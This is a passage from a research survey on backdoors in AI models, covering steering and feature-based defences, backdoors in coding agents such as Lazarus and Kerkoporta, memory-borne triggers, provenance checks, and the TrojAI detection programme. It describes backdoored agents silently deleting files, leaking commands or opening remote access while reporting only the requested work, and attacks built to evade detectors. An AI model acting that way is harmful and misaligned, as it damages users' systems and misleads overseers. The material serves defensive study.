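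Steering along a direction built from six of Anthropic's probe questions worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for steering to find the backdoor. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so earlier claims that steering is harmless may be too favourable if they relied on such tests.

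A direction can reveal a backdoor without controlling it. In the example above, the triggered prompt had activations (4, 4, 5). A push with α = −1.75 changes them to (0.5, 4, 5) and lowers the score from 8 to 1, the same as for the clean prompt. The third number is still 5, so if later layers use it to start the payload, the backdoor still works even though the score no longer reveals it.

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Two other directions each produced one task, and their sum produced an unrelated one. Hewitt built these directions deliberately, so they don't show how often this happens by accident, but they do show that a direction need not have one fixed meaning. A defender who finds that weak steering along a direction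 is safe therefore can't assume that stronger steering will have the same kind of effect.

### Structure that different backdoors share

Mahmoud and colleagues had more success with finer-grained directions. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. They compared a clean model with its backdoored versions on the same triggered prompts to find the features each backdoor had changed most. In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of three backdoors. They then tested these features on four backdoors they had not used to select them.

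The table shows how far steering against two of the features reduced attack success, compared with steering against a probe direction of Anthropic's kind:

| Reduction in attack success (%) | Feature 25828 | Feature 33881 | Probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 100 | 44 | 4 |
| Gives harmful advice when a prompt names a certain country | 81 | 79 | 38 |
| Misjudges sentiment, planted by fine-tuning | 0 | 96 | 4 |
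| Misjudges sentiment, planted by editing weights | 5 | 42 | 1 |

Pushing in the opposite direction could produce the payload on clean prompts. Feature 3459 produced it on 78% of prompts for the country backdoor and 89% for the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. The probe direction produced it on at least 99% of prompts for both, although it was poor at stopping either backdoor. The sentiment figures are weaker evidence than they look, because that task has only two possible answers and any push that made the model favour one of them would score well.

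Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that many backdoors use a common internal mechanism, perhaps one that switches a model between modes of behaviour. The results support some overlap, but no single feature worked against every backdoor, so a defender who didn't know the payload wouldn't know which feature to suppress. Suppression also only partly affected backdoors made by editing weights. If the mechanism handles mode changes in general, it may also respond when a user legitimately asks a model to play a role.

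The shared features worked moderately well as detectors. A classifier trained on one backdoor and applied unchanged to the others had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.81 across six models. It outperformed the probes on five of them, but on Qwen3-32B, the largest, it scored 0.66 and the probes scored 0.70. The best single feature for each model scored between 0.70 and 0.87, but a defender wouldn't know in advance which feature that was.

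The method may be most useful earlier, when a developer fine-tunes a model on data that might be poisoned. Mahmoud and colleagues removed the shared features from the activations during fine-tuning, so that training could not easily build a backdoor on them. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the success rate of a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers from 95% to 3%, and of the country backdoor from 89% to 2%. In one smaller model, the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32% to 29%. Backdoors that cause refusals were also harder to prevent, probably because refusing is part of a model's normal safety behaviour. Mahmoud and colleagues haven't tested the method against an attacker who designs a backdoor to avoid the shared features.

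Other researchers compare the suspect model with a related, cleaner model. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* describes a 2026 method that trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts. The trained model also matches the suspect model on new harmless prompts, but it doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, so the remaining differences point towards the backdoor. These differences begin to appear on prompts that almost activate the backdoor, which helps in searching for the trigger.

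In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models with those in the original versions. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including planted backdoors, and the neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The comparison requires the original model, which a buyer may not have. In a benchmark from *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which includes a backdoor designed to evade detection, some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

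### Reasoning as a defence

The owner of a model that reasons in writing can read its reasoning, and the models in *Sleeper Agents* stated their plan openly in their scratchpads. The distilled models kept the backdoor without writing the plan down, so a clean-looking answer without reasoning is no evidence that a model lacks a backdoor. The coding model in *Kerkoporta* was also a reasoning model, and its backdoor worked about 95% of the time.

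In September 2026, Corallo and colleagues studied a different kind of reasoning, in which fixed logical rules turn a neural network's observations of images into an answer. In one task, a network recognised handwritten digits and a program did the arithmetic. The attacker could alter training pictures and their answers but not the program. For comparison, they also trained ordinary networks that had the same image-reading part but learned to give the answer directly. They tested eight backdoor settings on four tasks, including a driving task.

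The systems with fixed rules resisted backdoors better on average, but the protection depended on which output the attacker wanted. Suppose a system reads one digit from a picture and adds 7, which it receives separately, so the answer must be between 7 and 16. An attacker can't make the trigger produce 3, but can make it produce 12 by getting the network to read the marked digit as a 5, which the program then correctly adds to 7.

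Corallo and colleagues call a target reachable if some reading of the picture can produce it under the rules. The rules blocked unreachable targets but gave little protection when the attacker would accept any wrong answer. They also didn't stop the network from learning to misread marked pictures.

No separate program enforces rules on a language model's written reasoning. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a backdoor can change both, and the model can reach the attacker's answer through steps that look sensible.

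## Tool-using agents built on tampered models

A person usually reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but a tool-using agent often acts without that check. The agent's model writes commands, and a program called a harness (such as Claude Code, Codex CLI or OpenClaw) runs them, often with the same permissions as the user.

*Kerkoporta* describes the process as a loop. At step k, the model receives a context cₖ, which contains its instructions, a list of tools and a record of the session so far. It returns an action aₖ. The harness carries out the action and obtains a result oₖ, and both become part of the next context:

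cₖ₊₁ = cₖ followed by (aₖ, oₖ)

The payload can therefore be an action, such as deleting a folder or stealing a password, instead of a bad answer. The harness runs it like any other command because it is a valid call to a tool the agent is allowed to use. The trigger can arrive in oₖ, which may be a web page, a file or an error message, so the attacker never has to talk to the agent. A trigger that the model read at step 3 may also still be in its context at step 40, much as the grid-world agent's memory outlasted the patch.

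### A backdoor in a few neurons

On 10 November 2026, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft published Lazarus, the attack described earlier that edits a few idle neurons without retraining the model. Success depended on the model and on how many example sessions they used to fit the edit:

| Model | Neurons edited | Example sessions | Triggered sessions with the payload (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8 |
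| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7 |

Zeng and colleagues call Qwen and a third model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, "equally vulnerable", though the table doesn't quite support this for Qwen. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), success on those two models ranged from 51% to 99.5%, depending on the setup. One edit also carried over to an agent format the researchers hadn't used to fit it, but there the model produced exactly the right action only 40% of the time.

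Most of these figures come from scoring the model on recorded sessions, with a harmless command that prints a marker as the payload. They measure how often the model outputs that command, not how often a whole attack succeeds. When Nemotron generated its own text, it produced the command in about 99% of sessions with the trigger and, in one setup, in 0.14% of sessions without it. At that lower rate, a tester who ran 1,000 clean sessions and checked every command would have about a 75% chance of seeing the payload at least once.

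In a demonstration, a backdoored Nemotron model had to repair a web server. It worked normally for three turns. When the server then returned a connection error, the model output a command that downloaded a script and ran it with full administrator rights inside the test environment. The backdoor only had to produce one short command, because the script could contain anything the attacker wanted.

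Ordinary benchmarks showed little sign of the tampering. The edited Qwen models kept most of their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, and their pass rate on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, fell from 46.59% to 42.05%. Those percentages fit 41 and 37 passes out of 88, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Zeng and colleagues report that an AI agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.5, discovered the central idea of the attack by itself in February 2026. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents plant backdoors in five models that interpret images, for less than $30 each. The trigger worked 93% to 100% of the time on models that screen images for unsafe content, and 78% to 100% on models that read text in images. These models don't use tools, but the low cost suggests that attackers will need less expertise.

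### Coding agents trained on poisoned data

Two days after the Lazarus paper, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray* that attackers can also target coding agents through a poisoned dataset or checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), which can lead an agent to run the attacker's code. *Kerkoporta*, by researchers at Microsoft and Northeastern University, measures such an attack in detail.

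The previous section described a backdoor that survived reinforcement learning. The study it came from covered two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, and three payloads. The researchers put the trigger in five popular open-source projects and gave the agents ordinary tasks in them. In one example, the user asked the agent to find leftover "to do" notes. The agent ran the payload alongside the search and mentioned only the notes in its final reply.

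The training set contained about 2,400 clean examples. The table shows attack success on the five projects when the researchers added poisoned examples equal to 25% or 50% of that number:

| Attack success rate (%) | 4B, 25% | 4B, 50% | 9B, 25% | 9B, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the working files | 63.4 | 84.4 | 49.2 | 94.0 |
| Leaks the user's commands | 32.7 | 94.8 | 58.4 | 84.1 |
| Opens the machine to remote control | 44.3 | 89.7 | 57.9 | 89.0 |

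On tasks like those in the training data, each of these backdoors worked at least 85.9% of the time. They worked less often on unfamiliar projects, where the leaking payload never succeeded when 10% or less of the training data was poisoned. An outsider who slipped a few examples into somebody else's dataset would therefore probably fail with this method, but someone who publishes the whole dataset or the finished checkpoint can poison as much of the data as they want.

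Eleven of the twelve combinations in the table produced no accidental activations, and the other produced the payload in 5% of clean runs.

The backdoors also worked in harnesses that the researchers hadn't used in training. In one test, the two models had success rates of 97% and 91% in Claude Code, the harness the researchers had used to prepare the poisoned examples. In Pi, an open-source harness, the rates were 74% and 77%, and in Codex CLI they were 37% and 63%.

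The researchers also tied the backdoor to one harness by making the payload depend on both the trigger and the presence of a tool that only Claude Code offers. With both present, the smaller model produced the payload 62.8% of the time and the larger one 95%. Neither produced it when the tool was missing or the model ran in Pi. A buyer who tests a model in one harness and uses it in another could miss such a backdoor even when testing with the right trigger.

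The smaller model regained most or all of its ordinary performance, finishing above its original score on one benchmark and two points below it on another. The larger model fell from 54.3% to 47.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and reinforcement learning didn't raise that figure. Much of the loss came from runs that exceeded the time limit; without them, the drop was from 59.2% to 57.9%. A buyer who knew the original model's score and kept the time limit might well notice the drop.

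### How one triggered step affects later ones

An agent that keeps notes can carry the effects of a trigger into later work. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, divided an agent's work into planning, memory and tool use. At each step t, the agent makes a plan pₜ, retrieves stored material mₜ and receives a tool's output oₜ. All three then join the text that it sees at the next step:

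xₜ₊₁ = xₜ ∪ {pₜ, mₜ, oₜ}

Suppose a coding agent retrieves a note containing a trigger. The note changes the agent's plan, which now includes deleting a database, and a tool carries out the deletion. The tool reports success, and the next plan treats the missing database as normal. If the agent saves a summary of the job, a later task may retrieve it. Even if each new task had only a 20% chance of retrieving the original note, the chance that at least one of the next ten would do so is

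1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Feng and colleagues put triggers into the plans, memories or tool outputs of agents that answered questions, wrote code, drove a simulated car or shopped on the web. They mostly tampered with the material around the model, not its weights, so many of these attacks are closer to prompt injection than to the backdoors in the rest of this section. They still show where an agent is likely to pick up and reuse a trigger. The average success rates were:

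| Model family | Planning (%) | Memory (%) | Tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.6 | 78.0 | 60.3 |
| Claude | 10.4 | 54.8 | 23.1 |
| Gemini | 39.5 | 75.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen | 35.4 | 55.5 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek | 27.8 | 38.9 | 42.2 |

Attacks through memory worked best in every model family except DeepSeek. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the agent repeatedly putting retrieved material back into its context. The GPT figures are averages of attack success. Feng and colleagues call them rates of "trigger persistence" in their abstract, but they don't measure how many later steps a trigger affected.

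The averages also combine very different results. The two tool attacks on GPT models had success rates between 3.7% and 95.8%, depending on the attack and the task. The averages don't appear to include the web-shopping results, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed a planning trigger 97.4% of the time and the one GPT model tested never did.

The driving task gives the best evidence that effects build up. One planning attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on every open-weight model when the agent was driving, but no more than about 22% of the time when it was answering questions or writing code. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to the way each bad driving decision changes the situation the agent faces next. This is plausible, but the tasks also had different payloads, and a sudden stop may be easier to cause than a deleted database.

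Checking whether the agent completes its tasks isn't enough to catch these attacks. In one coding test, a memory attack succeeded 88.3% of the time while the agent still completed 75.9% of its tasks, compared with 78.5% without the attack. Feng and colleagues also tried a detection method designed for single answers, which looks for words to which the model assigns unusually high probability, but it only weakly separated triggered runs from normal ones.

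### What signatures and provenance records establish

The open-weight model behind an agent is often an altered copy of the developer's release, taken from a public hub. Some users pay a hosting company to run it. Anyone who can change the file along the way, including someone using a stolen account, could add a backdoor.

Digital signatures can reveal a swapped file but not a dishonest publisher. A provenance record adds history, such as the starting model and the changes made to it, but it doesn't show that the result is safe either. A signature also loses its value if an attacker gains control of the publishing process. In June 2026, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, attackers hijacked publishing credentials and released malicious versions of 32 ordinary software packages with supply-chain integrity signatures.

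Provenance is more useful when it lets a defender compare a model with its original. Zeng and colleagues note that normal fine-tuning and compression change many weights, whereas their attack makes large changes to a few. They recommend that hubs compare each model with its declared base and display the model's history and audit status before anyone can download it.

Comparing a model with its original can miss backdoors. *Kerkoporta* planted its backdoors by fine-tuning, so the changes would probably look much like those in a legitimate fine-tuned model. If the pretraining data was already poisoned, as in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the original contains the backdoor too and the comparison won't reveal it.

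Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can identify unusual edits to weights. Zeng and colleagues had an agent build a detector, which flagged 91.4% of edited models without access to the originals, but also flagged 9.7% of clean ones. If a hub held 100,000 models and 100 of them had such a backdoor, the detector would find about 91 and wrongly flag about 9,700. Dabholkar and colleagues' AI auditor caught every backdoored model and raised no false alarms, but they tested only a handful of models.

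Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and that reliable detection requires the original, unmodified weights (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*).

### Limiting the damage

A defender who isn't sure a model is clean can still restrict what it can do. The Lazarus payload must be able to run a command and connect to the attacker's server. To steal anything, it also needs access to something valuable. To limit all three, Microsoft recommends running an agent's code in a sandbox (an isolated environment), restricting outgoing network traffic, and giving the agent only the files and credentials it needs for the task.

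Blocking outgoing traffic would stop *Kerkoporta*'s leaking payload from sending anything out, but it wouldn't stop the payload that deletes files. A sandbox would limit the deletion to the copies inside it, and those could be recovered from a backup.

Microsoft also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, such as running commands or changing permissions. This is a strong safeguard if the person reads each request, but a coding agent may issue dozens of commands in a session, and someone who has approved fifty harmless ones may not look closely at the next. Zeng and colleagues advise logging commands, file changes and network calls as well. A log may not stop the first theft, but it can show what the agent did if the agent's summary leaves it out.

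Permissions offer less protection when the payload is part of the work the user asked for. A coding agent needs no unusual access to write a program with a hidden flaw, as the models in *Sleeper Agents* did. Because the user then runs the program outside the sandbox, somebody still has to review the code.

### Stated risks and real attacks

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They called this use a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*).

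A publisher that put a backdoor in its own official release would be especially hard to catch, because the signature would be genuine and there might be no clean original for comparison. This is a reason for caution with any supplier, in any country, but it isn't evidence that a particular model has a backdoor. To demonstrate one, somebody would have to produce a trigger that reliably sets off a payload, or find the mechanism in the weights.

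The Hacker News reported in November 2026 that Microsoft had not seen any attacker use the Lazarus technique. Security researchers had no record of real *BadBone* attacks either. Each statement covers only one technique, so neither rules out attacks by other methods. A real attack could also go unrecognised, because an investigator who found a strange command in an agent's log might blame a malicious web page or an ordinary mistake before suspecting the model's weights.

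In the documented cases from 2026, attackers targeted people who use coding agents by tampering with the software around the model. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) describes a June attack that used a contributor's stolen account to add files to one of Microsoft's code repositories. The files stole credentials when a developer opened the repository in Claude Code, Gemini CLI or certain other programs. GitHub disabled 73 repositories in response. In October, Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analysed an add-on that used Claude Code's name and gave attackers lasting remote access. The add-on is a backdoor in the older sense of a secret way into a computer, and it works whether or not the model has been tampered with.

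## The US programme to detect backdoored models

In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a programme to develop tools for detecting backdoors in finished models. IARPA concentrated on finished models because organisations that buy or download one often can't see its training data. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), sets out the results.

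### Hidden models and scores

NIST and its partners built 19,264 models for 27 rounds and put backdoors in about half of the models. The rounds started in June 2020 with street signs, and later ones covered text classification, object detection, reinforcement learning and malware detection. From 2024 they included language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

In each detection round, NIST released some models and said which ones had backdoors, so that research teams could develop their detectors. The teams submitted the detectors as software packages, and NIST ran them offline on hidden models. This stopped the teams from examining the hidden models by hand. They could still submit a new version about every 12 hours and learn from the scores, so NIST kept another set of models in reserve to check for overfitting. NIST also made the task harder by releasing fewer example models, from 1,000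 in the first round to 12 in the first language-model round.

The backdoors also became harder to find. Some triggers worked only on one class of sign. NIST trained models to behave this way by putting the same mark on other signs in the training data and leaving their labels correct. Other triggers had to have a certain colour or position, and some were photo filters that changed the colour of the whole picture. In one object-detection example, a mark on a zebra made the model miss that zebra but still detect the others in the herd. In a driving simulation, other moving objects triggered the backdoor by taking up positions around the agent, which then headed for an obstacle.

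A detector had to give the probability that each model was backdoored. NIST initially scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, the average over all models of

−ln(probability given to the correct answer)

Lower scores are better, and a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. A detector that gives 90% probability to the wrong answer scores 2.3 on that model, and one that gives 99% scores 4.6. One detector in the August 2020 round ranked the models moderately well but scored 6.19, far worse than a constant 50%, because it gave extreme probabilities to wrong answers. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without improving detection.

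NIST later switched to AUC (the AUROC used earlier for probes), which measures how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a buyer checking a single model has to choose a threshold.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme. Neural Cleanse (2019), which did badly on real objects such as sunglasses in an earlier section, introduced the best-known version for images. It describes a possible trigger with a pattern p, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers the picture at each pixel:

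marked picture = (1 − m) × x + m × p

The original picture x is unchanged where m is 0, the pattern replaces it where m is 1, and the two blend equally where m is 0.5.

For each class t, the defender looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

average error when t is taken as the correct answer for the marked pictures + λ × (sum of m over all pixels)

The first part falls as the model assigns more of the marked pictures to t. The second part penalises large masks, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

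The defender starts with a random mask and pattern and applies them to a batch of clean pictures. An algorithm calculates how a small change to each number in the mask and pattern would affect the total, then adjusts the numbers to reduce the total. This resembles training, except that the model's weights stay fixed. The defender repeats these steps until the model classifies nearly all the pictures as t and the mask has stopped shrinking, then does the same for every other class.

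In a clean model, it usually takes a large change to turn pictures of every digit into a "0". A backdoor provides a shortcut, so the mask for the attacker's target should be unusually small. Suppose the search gives these mask sizes, in pixels, for the ten digits:

8, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 74, 78, 80, 85

The median is 71. The distances from the median are 63, 11, 7, 5, 1, 1, 3, 7, 9 and 14, and their median is 7. Neural Cleanse multiplies this by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives 10.4. The smallest mask is therefore 63 ÷ 10.4 = 6.1 units below the median. The usual limit is 2, so the defender flags that class. The next smallest mask, at 60 pixels, is only 1.1 units below.

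The search follows a slope, so it works only if a partial trigger has some effect. The toy classifier from the beginning of the report provides no slope to follow until almost the whole pattern is present, because its hidden unit stays at 0 until then. Backdoors made by ordinary training usually respond a little to incomplete triggers, but an attacker can change this. Researchers in the programme designed an attack called GRASP that alters how quickly the model's output changes around triggered inputs, and it evaded detectors that rely on such slopes.

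Inversion is also slow. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* that Neural Cleanse needs more than eight days for a model with 250 classes, or over 46 minutes per class. If the trigger works only on one class of picture, the defender may have to search every ordered pair of classes, which means 62,250 pairs for 250 classes. K-Arm, a method from the team that included Purdue University, concentrates on classes whose masks are small or shrinking fast. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with older methods.

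Object detectors were even harder to scan, because they propose many boxes in each picture and the trigger might affect any of them. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model in a round with a limit of ten minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN first tests all the boxes briefly, then continues only with those that have begun to move towards the target class. It finished in a few hundred seconds.

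Text presents another difficulty because no word is 10% of the way from "good" to "bad". PICCOLO, the team's method for text classifiers, replaces an unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, which the search can adjust gradually. The search seldom recovers the exact trigger phrase, so PICCOLO checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the most likely words. On 3,839 models from three rounds and on two newer attacks, PICCOLO had an AUC of about 0.9.

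### Looking only at the weights

Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's weights, without running the model. The defender summarises each layer with figures such as the largest weight, the average and the spread, then trains a classifier on the summaries of models already known to be clean or backdoored. Once trained, the classifier can check a model very quickly, but the training models must be similar to the suspect one.

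A backdoor can leave a statistical sign in the final layer of an image classifier. Suppose the earlier layers reduce each picture to three numbers, the last of which is 0 unless the trigger is present. A picture of class A gives (3, 1, 0). The weights for class A are (2, 0, 0), so its score is 6. The weights for the attacker's target, class B, are (0, 2, 5), so its score is 2. If the trigger changes the last number to 1, B's score rises to 7 and the model classifies the picture as B. The weights for A add up to 2 and those for B add up to 7, so B stands out even to someone who doesn't know the trigger.

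A team at the University of California, San Diego, used this observation to build a detector that adds up the weights for each class and applies a standard test for outliers. But an attacker can weaken the sign by making the earlier layers respond more strongly to the trigger. If the last number rises to 10 instead of 1, a weight of 0.5 has the same effect as the weight of 5, and B's weights add up to only 2.5.

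Yu, Fang and colleagues found that real backdoors vary in a similar way. Some raise the target's average weight, others raise the constant added to its score, and others change only the shape of the distribution. Their tool, DFBScanner, combines several of these signs. On a benchmark with more than 5,000 backdoored image classifiers, it caught 97.17% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean ones. It takes about a millisecond per model, which is fast enough to check every upload to a public hub. But if one model in 1,000 on the hub had a backdoor, as in the earlier example, only about one in eleven of the models it flagged would actually be backdoored.

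Weight analysis is much easier when all the models began as copies of the same original, because the defender can subtract the original and look at what changed. Models trained from scratch start from different random weights, and their hidden units end up in different orders. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, doesn't change what a network does, but it moves the weights to different places in the file. A classifier that checks for a suspicious weight in one place will then miss it.

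One remedy is to sort the weights in each layer by size before comparing models. This raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for networks trained from scratch on handwritten digits. But sorting discards each weight's position, and it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for street-sign models of one type, which shared a starting point.

### Where each method worked

The table gives the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach in five rounds:

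| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Text tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Street signs, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The two object-detection rounds are the most useful to compare. The 2022 models came from one dataset and two network designs, so a weight-analysis classifier trained on the released models had seen examples much like the hidden ones. The 2023 round mixed several datasets and designs, and weight analysis did far worse. Trigger inversion did only slightly worse, probably because it tests a model's behaviour and depends less on the internals of similar models.

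Weight analysis became less accurate as models grew when the dataset and trigger were held fixed, since a larger network can spread a backdoor over many small changes. The relationship is uncertain because larger models also have more features to compare, which makes overfitting more likely when there are few examples.

In reinforcement learning, the models were small and weight analysis did very well. Its AUC was 1.00 in LavaWorld, a lava-crossing game like the one Vyas and colleagues used, and up to 0.95 in a version with randomly placed lava. The programme's list of trigger-inversion results wrongly includes scores of 1.00 for both games from a method by SRI International, a research institute. That method measures how strongly each part of the agent's view affects its choice of action and its estimate of future reward, and doesn't reconstruct a trigger. In a clean agent, lava ahead counts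 against moving forward, but in one backdoored agent it had no such effect, even without the trigger.

### Why detectors did not carry over

NIST tested whether detectors written for one round worked on others. It ran the submissions from the second, third and fourth rounds, all on image classification, on the models from all three. One team's detectors did well on the third round, for which the team had designed them, but poorly on the second and fourth. Another team's entries improved over time, and some of its fourth-round detectors also did well on the second round and reasonably on the third.

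These rounds all involved the same task, and moving to another kind of data was harder. A detector that looks for a small patch in an image can't be used on a sentence, and one trained on the weights of image networks has learned what is normal for those networks. Reese and colleagues say that the general idea often survived a change of domain, but that the teams needed significant work to adapt it. SRI's method for games was a limited exception. Trained on LavaWorld, it reached an AUC of 0.98 on the randomised version without adjustment, but the two games are closely related.

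In the third round, a classifier that combined the outputs of five detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy of about 0.15, clearly better than a classifier built from any one team's detectors. The teams' detectors must therefore have been catching partly different backdoors. But the combined classifier also had to learn from models already known to be clean or backdoored, so it doesn't solve the problem of detecting backdoors in an unfamiliar domain.

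The programme's researchers also ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is weak evidence that there was none, because the detectors work poorly outside the conditions they were built for and could easily have missed one.

### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away an expensive model because a detector has flagged it is wasteful, so the last year of the programme included rounds on removal. NIST scored each attempt by a measure called fidelity:

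fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (share of normal performance kept)

If a repair lowers attack success from 80% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. For clean models, NIST set the first factor to 1, so a repair lost points only for lowering accuracy.

The report gives the best method's fidelity on images as 0.94 in one passage and 0.97 in another. Simple pruning scored 0.52. The best method, also from SRI, leaves the backdoor in the weights and corrects the network's internal activity for each picture. It learned these corrections from 288 similar street-sign models, half of them backdoored, with up to 20 triggered pictures from each. A defender facing a new kind of trigger would not have such examples.

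Attempts to remove backdoors from language models largely failed. The best entry reached a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time on average in the models it repaired. That score overstates its success, because the published averages imply that nine of the 21 test models were clean, so a tool that changed nothing would have scored 9 ÷ 21 = 0.43. By the same arithmetic, the best entry removed less than a fifth of the attack success. Another entry reduced attack success to about 40%, but its models then scored 25% on a four-option general knowledge test, the score expected from guessing.

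Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor remains an unsolved problem. A defender can reduce the threat but can't be certain that the model is clean. Repairing a model that never had a backdoor may only make it worse.

### Natural Trojans

Detectors also flagged clean models, sometimes because of a real flaw that nobody had planted. During normal training, a model can learn to rely on a misleading feature, such as the grass that appears in most pictures of cows. If adding that feature changes the model's answer on many pictures, trigger inversion will find it just as it finds a planted trigger.

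In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024), Tao, Cheng and colleagues searched for such triggers in 54 ordinary models from trusted sources, including the official website of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. They found 315, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model assign 93.82% of 50,000 test images to the same wrong class. A comparable planted trigger covered 4.6% of the picture. In a model that judges whether film reviews are favourable, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the model's judgement from positive to negative for about 90% of the targeted test reviews.

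They traced these weaknesses mainly to the composition of the training data, and partly to the model's design and the way it learned. Methods for detecting planted backdoors worked less well on natural ones. Retraining the models to resist such triggers removed some of these backdoors.

Tao and colleagues define a model as backdoored if it is accurate on ordinary inputs but one fixed change pushes most inputs to the wrong answer without changing how a person would classify them. This definition doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, whereas the one used elsewhere in this report requires somebody to have planted the behaviour and so excludes natural Trojans. Which definition is better depends on the purpose. A buyer who wants a safe road-sign classifier has good reason to reject models with either planted or natural backdoors, because anyone who finds a natural trigger can use it without having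 touched the training data. An investigator checking whether a supplier is dishonest has to tell the two apart, and the trigger alone may not be enough.

One of the Purdue team's tools, Ex-Ray, tries to separate planted triggers from natural ones. It first finds the smallest set of neurons whose activity, when swapped between pictures of two classes, also swaps the model's answers. If two people differed only in their noses, for example, these would be the neurons that respond to noses. If the reconstructed trigger works through much the same neurons, it is probably natural. Adding this check raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. However, the check could mistake a planted trigger for a natural one if the attacker built it from features that already distinguish the two classes.

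False alarms remained common. In nine of the programme's first twelve rounds, at least half of the teams wrongly flagged between 4% and 14% of the clean test models. The flagged models had often received stronger adversarial training than the others, but the pattern wasn't consistent, and the researchers did not establish how many of them contained a natural Trojan. NIST had tried to make its models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, partly to avoid such confusion. Not all models on public hubs have been trained this way, so detectors may raise more false alarms there.

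A finding about DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, shows how hard it can be to establish intent. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that the model wrote code with severe vulnerabilities 19% of the time in response to ordinary programming requests. The rate rose to 27.2% when the request said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location had no bearing on the task.

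This resembles the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* that made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. But CrowdStrike did not show that anyone had planted the behaviour, and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that the behaviour might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese rules on political content. The rise of eight percentage points fits that explanation reasonably well, since it is small compared with the success rates of most planted backdoors. However, an attacker could have chosen a weak backdoor because it would be hard to notice. Evidence about how DeepSeek trained the model would be more informative than further tests of its answers.

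### Scanners for language models

Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, which they call "a security crisis". They consider traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible for these models because there are so many possible inputs and new triggers are so subtle. Yet two teams had perfect AUCs in the programme's first language-model round.

The Purdue team's entry, BAIT, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10²² possible five-token triggers, but only 30,000 possible first tokens for a payload. A model that has learned a fixed payload tends to complete it when given the beginning, even without the trigger.

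BAIT therefore adds each possible first token after a set of ordinary prompts and checks what the model would generate next. After a common word such as "The", the continuation depends on the prompt, so no single token is likely on average. But after the first token of the payload, the same next token is likely whatever the prompt, and so is the one after that. BAIT flags the model if such a sequence scores above 0.9.

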